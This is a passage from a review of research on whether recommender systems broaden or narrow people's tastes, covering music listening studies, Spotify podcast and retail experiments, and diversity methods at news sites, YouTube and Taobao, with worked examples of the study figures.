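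The comparison between the two starting playlists is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. People who started with the more typical playlist moved further towards the genre, so the music they received probably affected which tracks they played most. But this could still reflect repeated plays of the assigned playlist, which would show that people tried the music, but not necessarily that they liked it.

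### Four weeks of electronic music

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports a 12-week study of 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal, run between May and July 2022. The researchers chose people who knew little about electronic music and did not often listen to it. For the first four weeks, participants listened to music as usual. For the next four, they heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday, 20 in all. They answered final questions four weeks after the mixes stopped.

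One group heard a different kind of electronic music each day, including ambient and electroacoustic. The other group heard only trance, a fast and energetic style. For each mix, the researchers chose four tracks that sounded alike, so both groups would have scored low on diversity within a single list, even though the first group's music varied more from day to day.

Because both groups heard electronic music, the study provides better evidence about diversity than about exposure. A difference between the groups is probably due to the variety of the mixes. A change in both groups might come from hearing electronic music, from answering the same questions six times, or from knowing what the researchers were interested in.

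To measure openness, the researchers asked participants whether they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, and gave one point for each yes. Openness had risen slightly by the end of the four weeks of mixes. Four weeks later, it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. The change did not differ significantly between the groups, so greater variety did not clearly make people more open to the music.

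The researchers also measured implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that people may not report when asked. Participants used two keys to sort pleasant words, unpleasant words and names of electronic genres as quickly as they could. Sorting faster when genre names shared a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant words counted as a positive association.

| Implicit association | Varied mixes: start | Varied mixes: week 12 | Trance only: start | Trance only: week 12 |
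|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18% | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| Neutral | 42% | 45% | 39% | 52% |
| Positive | 40% | 26% | 33% | 25% |

In the 2024 journal version of their study, Porcaro and colleagues conclude that recommendations may help listeners shed both positive and negative attachments to electronic music. This fits the trance group, where positive and negative associations both became less common. But in the varied group, positive associations became less common and negative ones more common. These figures don't show that variety made people dislike the music, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed, and uneven dropout had left the varied group with more positive scores at the start. They are also only weak evidence that variety removed negative feelings.

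The test may also have measured the wrong thing, because it used genre names such as "Vaporwave" and "Breakbeat" but participants never learned which genres they were hearing. Someone could enjoy a mix without feeling anything about the name of its genre.

Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each mix, participants could open a YouTube playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group and 9 in the trance group opened it. Median views were 11.5 in the varied group and 3.5 in the trance group. Wanting to know more about the music was different from liking it. The varied group seemed to like the mixes slightly less, although this difference was not statistically clear, and some of its members opened the playlists even for the sessions their group disliked most.

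A simple explanation for this result is that after two weeks of trance, people know roughly what the next playlist will contain, while someone who hears a new genre every day does not. The evidence is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 20 sessions as independent although the same people took part in all of them. A few especially curious people in the varied group could have opened many playlists. Interest in the playlists fell over the four weeks in both groups.

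The varied mixes also changed what people thought about electronic music. At the start, 79 per cent of the varied group disagreed that it mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the mixes, only about half disagreed, and this change was still there four weeks later. The trance group's views on this hardly changed. The varied group's views didn't obviously become more accurate, since much electronic music contains few acoustic instruments, but participants had evidently noticed the acoustic instruments in the mixes.

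At the end of the study, participants also compared their current views with what they remembered thinking before it began. Both groups said they now saw electronic music as more varied and suited to more occasions, and the change was larger in the varied group. They also remembered being less open to it before. These memories may be unreliable, because the openness scores participants gave at the time showed no significant change between the start and end of the study.

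### Gradual steps towards a genre

Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the music video company XITE tested whether people take to an unfamiliar genre more easily if recommendations approach it in small steps (*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, 2025). Participants picked 20 songs they enjoyed and a genre they wanted to get to know, then listened to six batches of 20 songs within two weeks.

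The researchers built a network that links each song to the ten songs most similar to it. To lead a country fan to hip-hop, for example, the system finds chains of similar songs that start at her favourites and end at songs central to hip-hop. Each batch takes her one step further along several of these chains.

One version of the system chose paths at random, and another learned from likes and dislikes. The learning version gives each path two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. It estimates the chance that the listener will enjoy the path as α ÷ (α + β), which is 0.5 at first. A like adds 1 to α and a dislike adds 1 to β. Paths with similar songs at the same step also receive part of the change. If the listener likes a song, the estimate for its path rises to 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, and the estimate for a path whose song has a similarity of 0.8 rises to 1.8 ÷ 2.8 = 0.64. The system then favours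 paths with high estimates but still tries some whose estimates are uncertain. A third group of participants got songs from the target genre from the beginning.

| | Immediate jump (6 people) | Gradual steps (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Songs liked, out of 120 | 14 | 45 |
| Share of target-genre songs liked | 12% | 34% |
| Final affinity for the genre, out of 7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness of the system, out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

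People who jumped straight into the genre felt more affinity for it at first, but their affinity soon fell. In the gradual groups, it rose steadily, which is the most direct sign in these studies that people came to like something over time. Participants whose system learned from feedback liked 40 per cent of the target-genre songs, compared with 28 per cent for those on random paths. These groups had only seven and eight people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

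The total number of likes exaggerates the benefit of small steps, because the early songs in the gradual groups resembled music that participants already enjoyed. The share of target-genre songs they liked is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that their tastes had changed. The gradual groups may have heard the parts of the genre closest to their existing tastes. The other group had to listen to up to 120 songs in one unfamiliar genre, and some may have got tired of it.

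Liang and Willemsen found that a typical playlist worked better for distant genres. This may not contradict the case for gradual steps, because both of their playlists stayed inside the chosen genre and participants could mix them with their ordinary listening during the week.

Records from the streaming service Deezer suggest that people also explore new music gradually. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) reports that listeners tend to start with tracks that are more popular and less typical of the new style, then move to less popular and more typical ones. A system that copied this pattern might begin with a well-known song on the edge of a genre. But the records can't show that this order helps people enjoy the music, since people are most likely to come across popular songs first anyway.

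### Broader feeds over days and weeks

Recent studies outside music provide less evidence that tastes change. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, tested two news feeds on 166 participants. Participants first chose topics and saved at least five articles, then returned 48 hours later to a new feed. For about half of them, 70 per cent of the articles in the new feed were similar to those they had saved, and for the rest 30 per cent were.

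Participants with the more similar feed said they were familiar with 71 per cent of the articles, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. But the two groups rated their feeds as almost equally diverse (3.80 and 3.82 out of 5) and were about equally satisfied with the articles they chose. This fits the evidence from single-session studies that people may not notice variety that a system has deliberately added.

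| Average number of articles clicked | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group that later got the similar feed | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Group that later got the dissimilar feed | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Clicks fell more with the dissimilar feed. Kasangu and colleagues call this difference not significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is best treated as a possible effect. If it is real, people who saw less familiar news clicked on less of it but were just as happy with what they chose.

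The researchers also found no significant change in participants' interest in any of 12 news topics. But participants answered the second set of questions about topics before they saw the new feed, so this shows only that their interests were stable over two days, not whether a broader feed would change them.

*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a longer field trial, in which people used a recommender over 53 days, with a diversity mode and other settings they could control. The click rate was again lower with the more diverse ranking, at 62 per cent, about 3 percentage points below standard personalisation. It also declined slightly over the trial, while the rate for standard recommendations stayed stable.

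If people had been acquiring a taste for the added material, their clicks on it should eventually have risen. But acquiring a taste may take repeated contact with the same kind of thing, and a diverse ranking can keep showing people different unfamiliar things before any of them becomes familiar. Participants changed their settings 248 times, and the paper concludes that diversity works best as an option that users control. That is a reasonable reading of the clicks, but the people who use such an option would mainly be those who already want more variety.

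Other recent research on long-term effects uses existing records instead of recruiting participants. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), for example, uses MovieLens and Last.fm records to examine when more novelty stops being useful to people. Such records cover many more choices than a small study can, but the people in them didn't receive the extra novelty a new system would add, so researchers have to infer how they would have responded.

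### Paid volunteers with goals of their own

People in these studies had reasons to keep listening that ordinary users don't have. Porcaro and colleagues paid £6 an hour and asked participants to listen to each mix in a quiet place. On a streaming service, someone who dislikes the first 20 seconds of an ambient track can skip it. Payment can therefore help people keep listening until unfamiliar music becomes rewarding, but it also makes their listening a poor sign of interest.

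Liang and Willemsen paid participants £1 for each session. Spotify did not give them access to daily listening records, so they asked participants afterwards how often they had played the playlist. Some may have overstated their listening because they had agreed to listen. The decline from 86 to 55 per cent suggests that many were willing to admit they had not listened much, although it can't show how accurate the answers were.

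Participants in the genre studies by Liang and Willemsen and by Nonnemaker and colleagues also chose what to explore. Someone who wants to learn about classical music will probably put up with more unfamiliar pieces than someone whose music service adds variety she didn't ask for. The results may apply to tools people open to explore, but they are weaker evidence about breadth objectives that work without users' knowledge. Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that a platform could use the same gradual method for its own purposes, such as leading people towards sponsored songs or more profitable products.

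The electronic music study is closer to a platform choosing for its users, because the researchers picked the genre. But the typical participant was already willing to listen to an hour of electronic music twice a week at the start (a median openness score of 4 out of 5). Only two people said they would not listen to even an hour a month. One heard the varied mixes and became more open, while the other heard trance and did not. Two people are far too few to show whether variety can make reluctant listeners more open.

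People who find a new genre boring are likely to leave a study early, so the average opinion of the genre could improve simply because those who liked it least had gone. In the Delft study, 30 people started and 21 finished, and the sample included staff of the music video platform, who probably care more about music than most people. For the last two sessions, Liang and Willemsen did not invite back some people who had spent very little time with the tool. Porcaro and colleagues analysed 94 of their 110 participants, and more people dropped out of the varied group than out of the trance group.

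### Listening without a prompt

In Liang and Willemsen's study, between a quarter and a third of participants used each playlist to discover songs or artists that weren't on it, mostly through Spotify's suggestions for the playlist, pages of related artists and other songs on the same album. But they started from an assigned playlist, and Spotify's recommender supplied much of what they found next.

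Opening a YouTube playlist in the electronic music study took more initiative, since participants weren't paid for it. But the researchers asked about it immediately after each mix, when the music was fresh in people's minds. Someone putting on ambient music in their free time a month later would be stronger evidence of a change in taste.

Porcaro and colleagues did not report whether participants played more electronic music, or a wider range of it, after the mixes stopped, although they collected records that could have shown this. Participants linked their Spotify accounts to ListenBrainz, a service that logs what people play, but technical problems left usable data from only 66 accounts. The researchers used these logs to describe participants' listening habits. Over the 12 weeks, these people played an average of 1,479 tracks, 56 of them electronic. Most of the electronic tracks were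 house or mainstream dance music by artists such as David Guetta and Avicii.

A better test would recommend unfamiliar music to some people, chosen at random, but not to others, then stop the recommendations and record what both groups played for several months. Researchers would also need to exclude plays that came from the study's own playlists or from a recommender that had adapted to what people played during the study. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of those playlists and recommendations for a change in listeners' tastes.

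Even frequent exploration doesn't necessarily change people's tastes. In the Deezer data, *Familiarizing with Music* reports no substantial difference in the stability of preferences between listeners with more interest in unfamiliar music and those with less. Some listeners may enjoy sampling new styles and still return to the same favourites.

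## Usage logs and field experiments: how personalisation affects breadth

Streaming services and online shops have complete records of what millions of people play or buy over months or years, which small listening studies rarely have. Most of these records come from ordinary personalisation, which aims at engagement and has no breadth objective. They show how varied people's choices are and who keeps using the service. However, people decide how much to rely on recommendations, so usage logs can't show what the recommendations caused. Measuring that requires a field experiment, which is a randomised comparison among users of a live service.

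### Generalists and specialists on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied more than 100 million Spotify subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. They judged how similar songs were from over 850 million playlists, mostly made by users. Using a method borrowed from language processing, they gave each song an embedding, a vector of 40 numbers. Songs that often appear in the same playlists have vectors that point in similar directions.

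The researchers then averaged the arrows for everything a person had played and measured how closely the songs pointed in that average direction:

score = average cosine similarity between each song played and the person's average song

Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a listener plays two songs equally often, and their arrows are equally long. If the arrows are 20 degrees apart, each is 10 degrees from the average, and her score is cos 10° = 0.98. If they are 120 degrees apart, her score is cos 60° = 0.5. People with high scores are specialists and those with low scores are generalists.

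Entropy over individual songs would miss this difference. As Anderson and colleagues point out, it gives the same value to someone who alternates between two Beatles songs and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

Generalists were much more likely to keep their subscriptions, and generalists on the free version were more likely to start paying. The researchers scored how varied people's listening was in July 2018 and checked whether they were paying subscribers a year later. The figures below are percentage-point differences from the average for all subscribers or all free users.

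| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers: share who left | 30 above average | 5 above average |
| Highly active subscribers: share who left | 3 above average | 7 below average |
| Most active free users: share who subscribed | 3 above average | 38 above average |

Anderson and colleagues also distinguished organic from programmed listening. Organic listening comes from a user's own searches and library, or from playlists that other users made. Programmed listening comes from personalised playlists, radio stations, charts and playlists by Spotify's editors. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening. People whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted from programmed music towards their own playlists.

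These findings raise the possibility that Spotify's recommendations keep people listening today but make them more likely to leave later, though the logs can't establish this. Someone might choose a personalised playlist when she wants an hour of similar songs, and search for music when she wants something different. Her programmed listening would then be narrower even if the playlists had no effect on her tastes. Programmed listening also includes music chosen by human editors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

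### Why generalists might stay

The link between diversity and retention could come from selection, meaning that people who listen widely are also more likely to stay for other reasons. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an engaged music lover, who might do both. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 casual listeners, most enthusiasts are generalists and most casual listeners are specialists. One in ten enthusiasts and four in ten casual listeners leave within a year, and how varied their listening is makes no difference within either group. Generalists would still leave less often than specialists overall, because more of them are enthusiasts.

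| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 800, of whom 80 leave | 200, of whom 20 leave |
| Casual listeners | 200, of whom 80 leave | 800, of whom 320 leave |
| Share who leave | 16% | 34% |

Specialists leave at more than twice the rate of generalists. But even if the service persuaded every casual listener to try more genres, four in ten would still leave.

Anderson and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people who had played similar numbers of songs, but people can play the same amount of music for different reasons. Someone who uses Spotify for running, dinner parties and her children's bedtime will look like a generalist and may find it hard to give up, while someone who plays as many songs but only at the gym will look like a specialist and could switch more easily. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already plan to keep using Spotify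 put more effort into building a varied library.

Diversity also seems to be a fairly stable trait. The correlation between subscribers' scores in July and August 2018 was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56. This stability makes selection more plausible, although some people's habits may have changed.

The paper includes a randomised experiment in which, for a week, 540,000 users of the free version heard playlists of songs from particular decades, ranked in different ways. When songs were ranked by their match to the listener instead of by popularity, specialists played 26 per cent more songs and generalists 10 per cent more, so personalisation worked better for people with narrow tastes. The experiment didn't test whether broader listening makes people stay. That would require giving randomly chosen users more varied recommendations and following them for months. Anderson and colleagues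 warn that even such a test could mislead, because "diverse" music can mean anything from a carefully chosen mixture to a random one.

### When people explore

Diversity in this sense also differs from exploration. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) followed 100,000 American subscribers from 2016 to 2019. It counted a discovery whenever someone played a track for the first time in those records. It also measured weekly turnover, the share of a week's plays that went to tracks the person hadn't played the week before. A track that someone returns to after several weeks therefore counts towards turnover but not as a discovery.

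People who explored more had only slightly more diverse listening. Diversity had a correlation of 0.15 with weekly turnover and 0.19 with discovery over the whole four years. A metal fan who plays 50 new metal tracks a week, for example, explores constantly but is still a specialist. Listeners aged 18 to 24 discovered the fewest tracks for the amount they played, yet by the later years their listening was more diverse than that of people over 45. A platform can therefore learn little from a link between diversity and retention about whether novelty would keep people subscribed.

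Exploration also came in bursts. Mok and colleagues measured how much each person's discovery rate varied from week to week, then shuffled the order of the person's plays and measured it again. Only 12 per cent of people had steadier discovery rates in their real histories than in the shuffled ones. Weeks with many discoveries tended to follow one another, and discoveries of older music peaked around Christmas, especially among older listeners. A system that adds the same amount of unfamiliar music every week would not match these patterns. The study can't show whether people would welcome extra novelty during a burst, and it has no data on people who left, because it included only those who subscribed and listened in every month.

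*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, used logs from the film site MovieLens and measured how varied the films were from the tags users had attached to them. The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, but the choices of people who followed them narrowed less than those of people who didn't, and the followers gave films higher ratings. This complicates the idea that following recommendations narrows people's choices. However, people had chosen whether to follow the recommendations. Those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with, or the system may have predicted their tastes better.

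### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

A field experiment at Spotify avoided this problem by randomly assigning recommendations. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed data from between 18 April and 2 May 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify.

In a Spotify experiment, everyone saw a row of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. A neural network chose the podcasts for 405,401 people using their music history and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country. The lists did not change during the experiment, and the row disappeared once a person streamed or followed any podcast. Spotify's only aim was to increase podcast listening.

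Holtz and colleagues measured the diversity of each person's listening as entropy over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. They also measured how much listeners differed from one another by comparing each person's mix of categories with the average mix. This second measure is 0 if everyone has the same mix.

| Outcome | Change with personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
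| Share of users who streamed a podcast | +36.3% |
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Average entropy among people who streamed | −11.5% |
| Average entropy over all users | +21.2% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

Personalisation raised the share of people who streamed a podcast from about 4.8 to 6.5 per cent. Each listener's podcasts were less varied on average, but listeners differed more from one another in what they streamed. Listening also spread more evenly over individual podcasts, and the Gini index for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

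### Why average entropy both rose and fell

Average entropy fell by 11.5 per cent among people who streamed and rose by 21.2 per cent over all users, because the second average includes everyone who streamed nothing. Holtz and colleagues gave these people an entropy of zero, so:

average over all users = share who streamed × average among those who streamed

Personalisation raised the share of users who streamed podcasts by 36.3 per cent and lowered the average among those who streamed by 11.5 per cent. Since 1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.21, the average over all users rose by about 21 per cent, only because more people tried podcasts.

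Spotify could therefore accurately report that personalisation made podcast listening more diverse or less diverse, depending on which users it counted. The figure for all users has the advantage of comparing two complete randomised groups. But it treats a person who plays no podcasts as if she had played only one kind, which is a poor measure of how narrow her tastes are. The average among listeners better shows whether people who listen to podcasts hear a wide range of them.

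That average may partly reflect who was listening, because personalisation drew in many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and these newcomers might simply prefer one kind of podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and found a similar fall of 11.3 per cent. They couldn't observe who these people were, so they estimated it from age, gender and how long each person had held an account. These details explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in listeners' entropy. The estimate could be wrong if newcomers differ from other listeners in further ways that affect entropy.

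Spotify's podcast labels add more uncertainty. People who streamed any podcasts did so only about one and a half times on average, so their entropy depended heavily on the labels of one or two podcasts. Someone who played a single episode of *World's Best Parents*, which had four category labels, would score 1.39 nats, while someone who played a single episode of *Trial By Stone*, which had one, would score 0. A personalised list with more single-label podcasts would therefore lower entropy even if nobody changed how many podcasts they tried. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall came from this, although they argue that podcasts with fewer labels probably cover fewer subjects.

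### After the experiment

People who saw personalised recommendations also streamed about 10 per cent more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, such as search and their own libraries. Among people who streamed podcasts there, entropy was 3.3 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people seek out for themselves. Part of the effect may simply come from people discovering a podcast on the home screen and then opening the next episode from their library.

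Holtz and colleagues kept tracking both groups until mid-July 2019. The effects on streaming and diversity shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions didn't give most people a lasting habit, and the researchers conclude that platforms can correct course if recommendations have unwanted effects.

However, conditions also changed after the experiment. Spotify briefly removed the row, then brought it back for everyone in late May, personalised but lower on the screen. In early June, it started giving podcasts more prominence for all users. The original comparison group was therefore getting personalised recommendations too from late May, which would have reduced the difference between the groups even if the first effects had lasted. Holtz and colleagues note that podcast streaming depended on how often people saw podcasts on the home screen,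 which varied considerably after the experiment. They also say their results can't show what years of personalisation would do.

### The opposite pattern in a shop

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found nearly the reverse in an experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and included 1.14 million visitors. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw a panel of other products viewed by people who had viewed the same item, and a similar number saw other products bought by people who had bought that item. The panels also took account of each visitor's own history on the site.

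Both panels concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product, and the one that used purchases had the larger effect. In Lee and Hosanagar's 2017 manuscript, the shop's five most popular detailed categories accounted for 10 per cent of purchases without recommendations and 14.5 per cent with the purchase-based panel. Less popular products also sold more, but popular ones gained more. If a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a popular product's rise from 90 to 109, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 10 to about 9 per cent.

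Individual shoppers' purchases may have become slightly broader, and didn't clearly become narrower. With the purchase-based panel, more people bought from several categories, but they often explored the same ones. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this diversity paradox from a model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*.

The evidence about individuals is weak, partly because most buyers bought only one item. The measure also barely changes when a person shops more widely. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each person's Gini index over all of the shop's categories, including those the person never bought from. With 963 categories, someone who buys from one scores 0.9990 and someone who buys equally from two scores 0.9979, a difference of about 0.001. The average was around 0.998 in every group, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

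### Personalising one place on a news site

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) found that personalisation narrowed what individuals read in the news, as it had for podcast listeners. The experiment ran on a major German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. Each time someone opened the home page, the site randomly showed either the editor's usual order or a version in which an algorithm picked the fourth article from about 80 that the editor had already put on the page. The study later appeared in a journal as Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024).

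The algorithm did worse than the editor when it had little information about a reader. With data from about 50 visits, its choices received 18.5 per cent more clicks than the editor's. Claussen and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's reading was by squaring the share of clicks in each news category and adding the squares. Someone who reads only sport gets a score of 1, and someone who divides her clicks equally among four categories gets 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

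In an experiment by Claussen and colleagues, personalisation made people's reading more concentrated on average. The effect appeared only after a delay and grew as people returned to the site, as one would expect from a system that needs time to learn their habits. People who read narrowly before the experiment became even narrower in their reading. The algorithm combined a reader's own clicks with current trends among all readers, and the researchers attribute the narrowing mainly to the reader's own clicks.

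The fourth article normally received about 3 per cent of the site's clicks, so the intervention was small. Readers also switched between the two versions from one session to the next. If personalised sessions changed someone's habits, the change could carry over into sessions with the editor's order, and the comparison would miss part of it.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a more recent experiment that found the opposite. A large Norwegian news organisation tested a mix of articles chosen by editors and articles chosen by an algorithm. A modest amount of personalisation increased clicks, content diversity and catalogue coverage, and made popular articles less dominant. Wider coverage isn't surprising if the alternative is a front page that shows everyone the same articles. The conflicting results on content diversity are harder to explain, but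 this experiment shows that personalised news doesn't have to be narrower.

### What could explain the conflict

The three older experiments compared personalisation with different alternatives, used different data and ran for different lengths of time.

| | Podcasts | Retail | German news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Podcasts popular with similar people | No recommendations | An editor's choice |
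| Main data used | The person's music history | Other people's views or purchases | The person's own clicks |
| Length | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | More than 20 weeks |
| Individual diversity | Fell | No clear change | Fell |

Much of the disagreement about aggregate diversity probably arises because studies compare personalisation with different alternatives. Suppose a group of people would play 200 different podcasts between them with no recommendations, 100 with personalised recommendations, and 40 if everyone saw the same ten hits. Personalisation would more than double aggregate diversity compared with showing the hits, but halve it compared with no recommendations. Holtz and colleagues compared personalisation with showing popular podcasts, though these varied by demographic group. Lee and Hosanagar compared it with no recommendations, arguing that no retailer they knew of showed general bestsellers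 on the page for a specific product.

The data behind the recommendations may matter more for individual diversity. A system that relies on a person's own history tends to recommend more of what she already likes. One that relies on other people's purchases can introduce her to new kinds of products, such as a camping stove after she looks at a tent, but it may steer everyone else to the same products. The German experiment supports this explanation, because the narrowing came mainly from readers' own clicks. Most of the retailer's visitors came to the site only once during the experiment, so its system often had little personal history to use. A longer test with regular customers might have found more narrowing.

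The type of item could also matter. Someone who reads about football today may want to read about it again tomorrow, but someone who has just bought a dishwasher is unlikely to want another. There would be good reason for even a highly personalised system to show that shopper something different.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because they measured the variety of categories, while Lee and Hosanagar measured the concentration of sales. This may explain the difference for individuals, because Lee and Hosanagar's index barely changes when a shopper buys from one more category. It doesn't explain the aggregate results, because the Gini index that Holtz and colleagues calculated for podcasts also showed that personalisation spread listening more widely.

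## Live platform tests of objectives that reward breadth

The field experiments on podcasts, shopping and news tested personalisation aimed at engagement, so any change in breadth was a side effect. Some platforms have deliberately widened the range of items they recommend and tested the changes on live users. Most published results are positive, but they come largely from the companies that built the systems. Tests by academic researchers have had more mixed results.

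### Scoring a whole set of videos

YouTube has acknowledged complaints that its recommendations were too similar. For example, someone who watched one snickerdoodle recipe might then see "endless cookie videos". This can happen on any platform that scores each item separately, as Twitter's engagement formula does.

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, describe a method that scores the set as a whole. A determinantal point process gives a set of items a high score when the items are good and unlike one another. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the system fills in a small table:

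| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | q₁² | q₁ × q₂ × s |
| Item 2 | q₁ × q₂ × s | q₂² |

The determinant of this table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two:

score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If both items have a quality of 1 and their similarity is 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If their similarity is 0, the score is 1. Two identical items score 0, however good they are. Each item can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The score for two items is the square of the area their arrows span, and for three items it is the square of the volume.

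With the five films from earlier, taking relevance as quality, the best sets of three look like this:

| List | Squared qualities, multiplied | Factor for similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (three thrillers) | 0.375 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| A, B, D (two thrillers, a documentary) | 0.211 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| A, D, E (one of each genre) | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 |

The chosen set includes the documentary but not the musical, because the musical's low relevance lowers the score more than its variety raises it. Maximal marginal relevance chose the same three films at λ = 0.7, but it considers only a candidate's similarity to the closest match among the films already picked. The determinant depends on every similarity in the set, so adding a third thriller lowers the similarity factor from 0.36 to 0.104. The designer still has to choose how to measure similarity and how strongly quality should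 affect the score.

Finding the best set of recommendations is slow, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 videos from 100. Systems therefore usually build the set one item at a time. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2018) presents a much faster way to do this, including a version for long feeds that only requires nearby items to differ. It reports that the method achieved a better balance of relevance and diversity on public datasets, and that a live A/B test confirmed the improvement.

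Wilhelm and colleagues report that diversifying recommendations on YouTube substantially increased engagement in both the short and long term. The long-term increase is more interesting, because people might click more on any page that has just changed. But the method rearranges videos the system already expects someone to like, and it replaced simpler rules on a service where near-duplicates were a known problem. The gain may therefore come from removing repetition rather than from widening anyone's interests. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar with books: diversification clearly helped only the algorithm they suspected of being repetitive.

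### Rewarding discoveries

A determinantal point process adds variety to one page at a time. Minmin Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tried to encourage variety over time on a platform with billions of users. Their recommender used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. One of their changes raised the reward when a person enjoyed something outside her known interests:

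reward = c × enjoyment, if the interest is new to her

reward = enjoyment, otherwise

The designer multiplies the reward for unfamiliar videos by c, a number above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system measures enjoyment in minutes watched, and a viewer who mostly watches cooking would spend five minutes on another recipe or four on a pottery video. Without the bonus, the recipe scores higher. With c = 1.5, the pottery video scores 6 and the recipe still scores 5. If she skips the pottery video after a few seconds, it scores almost nothing. The bonus is therefore close to a reward for serendipity, because the system gets little reward for showing her unfamiliar videos she doesn't want.

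Chen and colleagues also tried making the system's choices less predictable, which adds variety whether or not users like it. When they compared the methods, they linked serendipity in particular to a better long-term experience. They judged that experience partly by how many casual users became regular ones, which is a longer-term measure than clicks but still only tracks use.

*Where to Explore* (2025), a paper on video streaming, states that unfamiliar content often reduces engagement in the short term, especially when a service displays it prominently or shows it to the wrong people. Viewers on these services see a few rows on the homepage and seldom search, so each row used for exploration replaces something they would be more likely to watch.

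An ordinary A/B test tends to make exploration look less valuable than it is. When one group of users tries out new videos, the model learns from their responses and can improve recommendations for everyone, including the comparison group, which benefits without having to try the new videos itself. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su and colleagues at Google avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group could see only its own share of the catalogue, so videos discovered through exploration in one group could not help the other.

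Su and colleagues then found that exploration increased the number of videos that went on to attract an audience outside the slots reserved for exploration. In a separate experiment, they removed part of the catalogue, and people's experience got worse. From these two results, they concluded that exploration helps users in the long run by enlarging the pool of videos worth recommending.

The design solves a real problem, but it measures the benefit in two steps, each from a different experiment. Removing established videos may also hurt users more than adding newly discovered ones helps them. The exploration is mainly a way to find out which new videos are good, so it can raise coverage of the catalogue without introducing any particular viewer to a new subject.

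### Language models that suggest new interests

A recommender trained on past behaviour has little data for predicting interests a person has never shown. A large language model is trained on text about how interests relate, so it can suggest that someone who watches videos about sourdough and houseplants might enjoy home fermentation, even if few viewers on the platform have moved from those topics to that one.

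Wang and colleagues (2024), another Google team, tested this on a short-video service. They sorted videos into clusters with short descriptions. A language model used the descriptions of a few clusters a person had recently watched to name a new cluster, and the ordinary recommender then picked videos from it. The language model did not need information about individual videos, which change too fast for it to stay current. Wang and colleagues reported that people explored more new interests and enjoyed the platform more.

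*Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi et al., 2025) describes a similar system at Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. One language model condenses a customer's long history into a profile. Another, trained on people's judgements of serendipity, proposes products the customer might not expect but would welcome. The system prepares these suggestions in advance, because a language model is too slow to run each time someone opens the app. In the live test, customers clicked on and bought more of the products Taobao counted as serendipitous, while overall revenue changed little.

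A purchase is better evidence of value than a click, and Taobao customers in an earlier survey were more satisfied with recommendations they found serendipitous. But Taobao's result concerns products that the company itself labelled serendipitous, and Taobao showed customers more of them. Customers might have bought these products in place of other surprising ones they would have found anyway. Researchers would need to compare everything the two groups bought to learn whether customers' shopping became broader.

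### Broader choices on MovieLens

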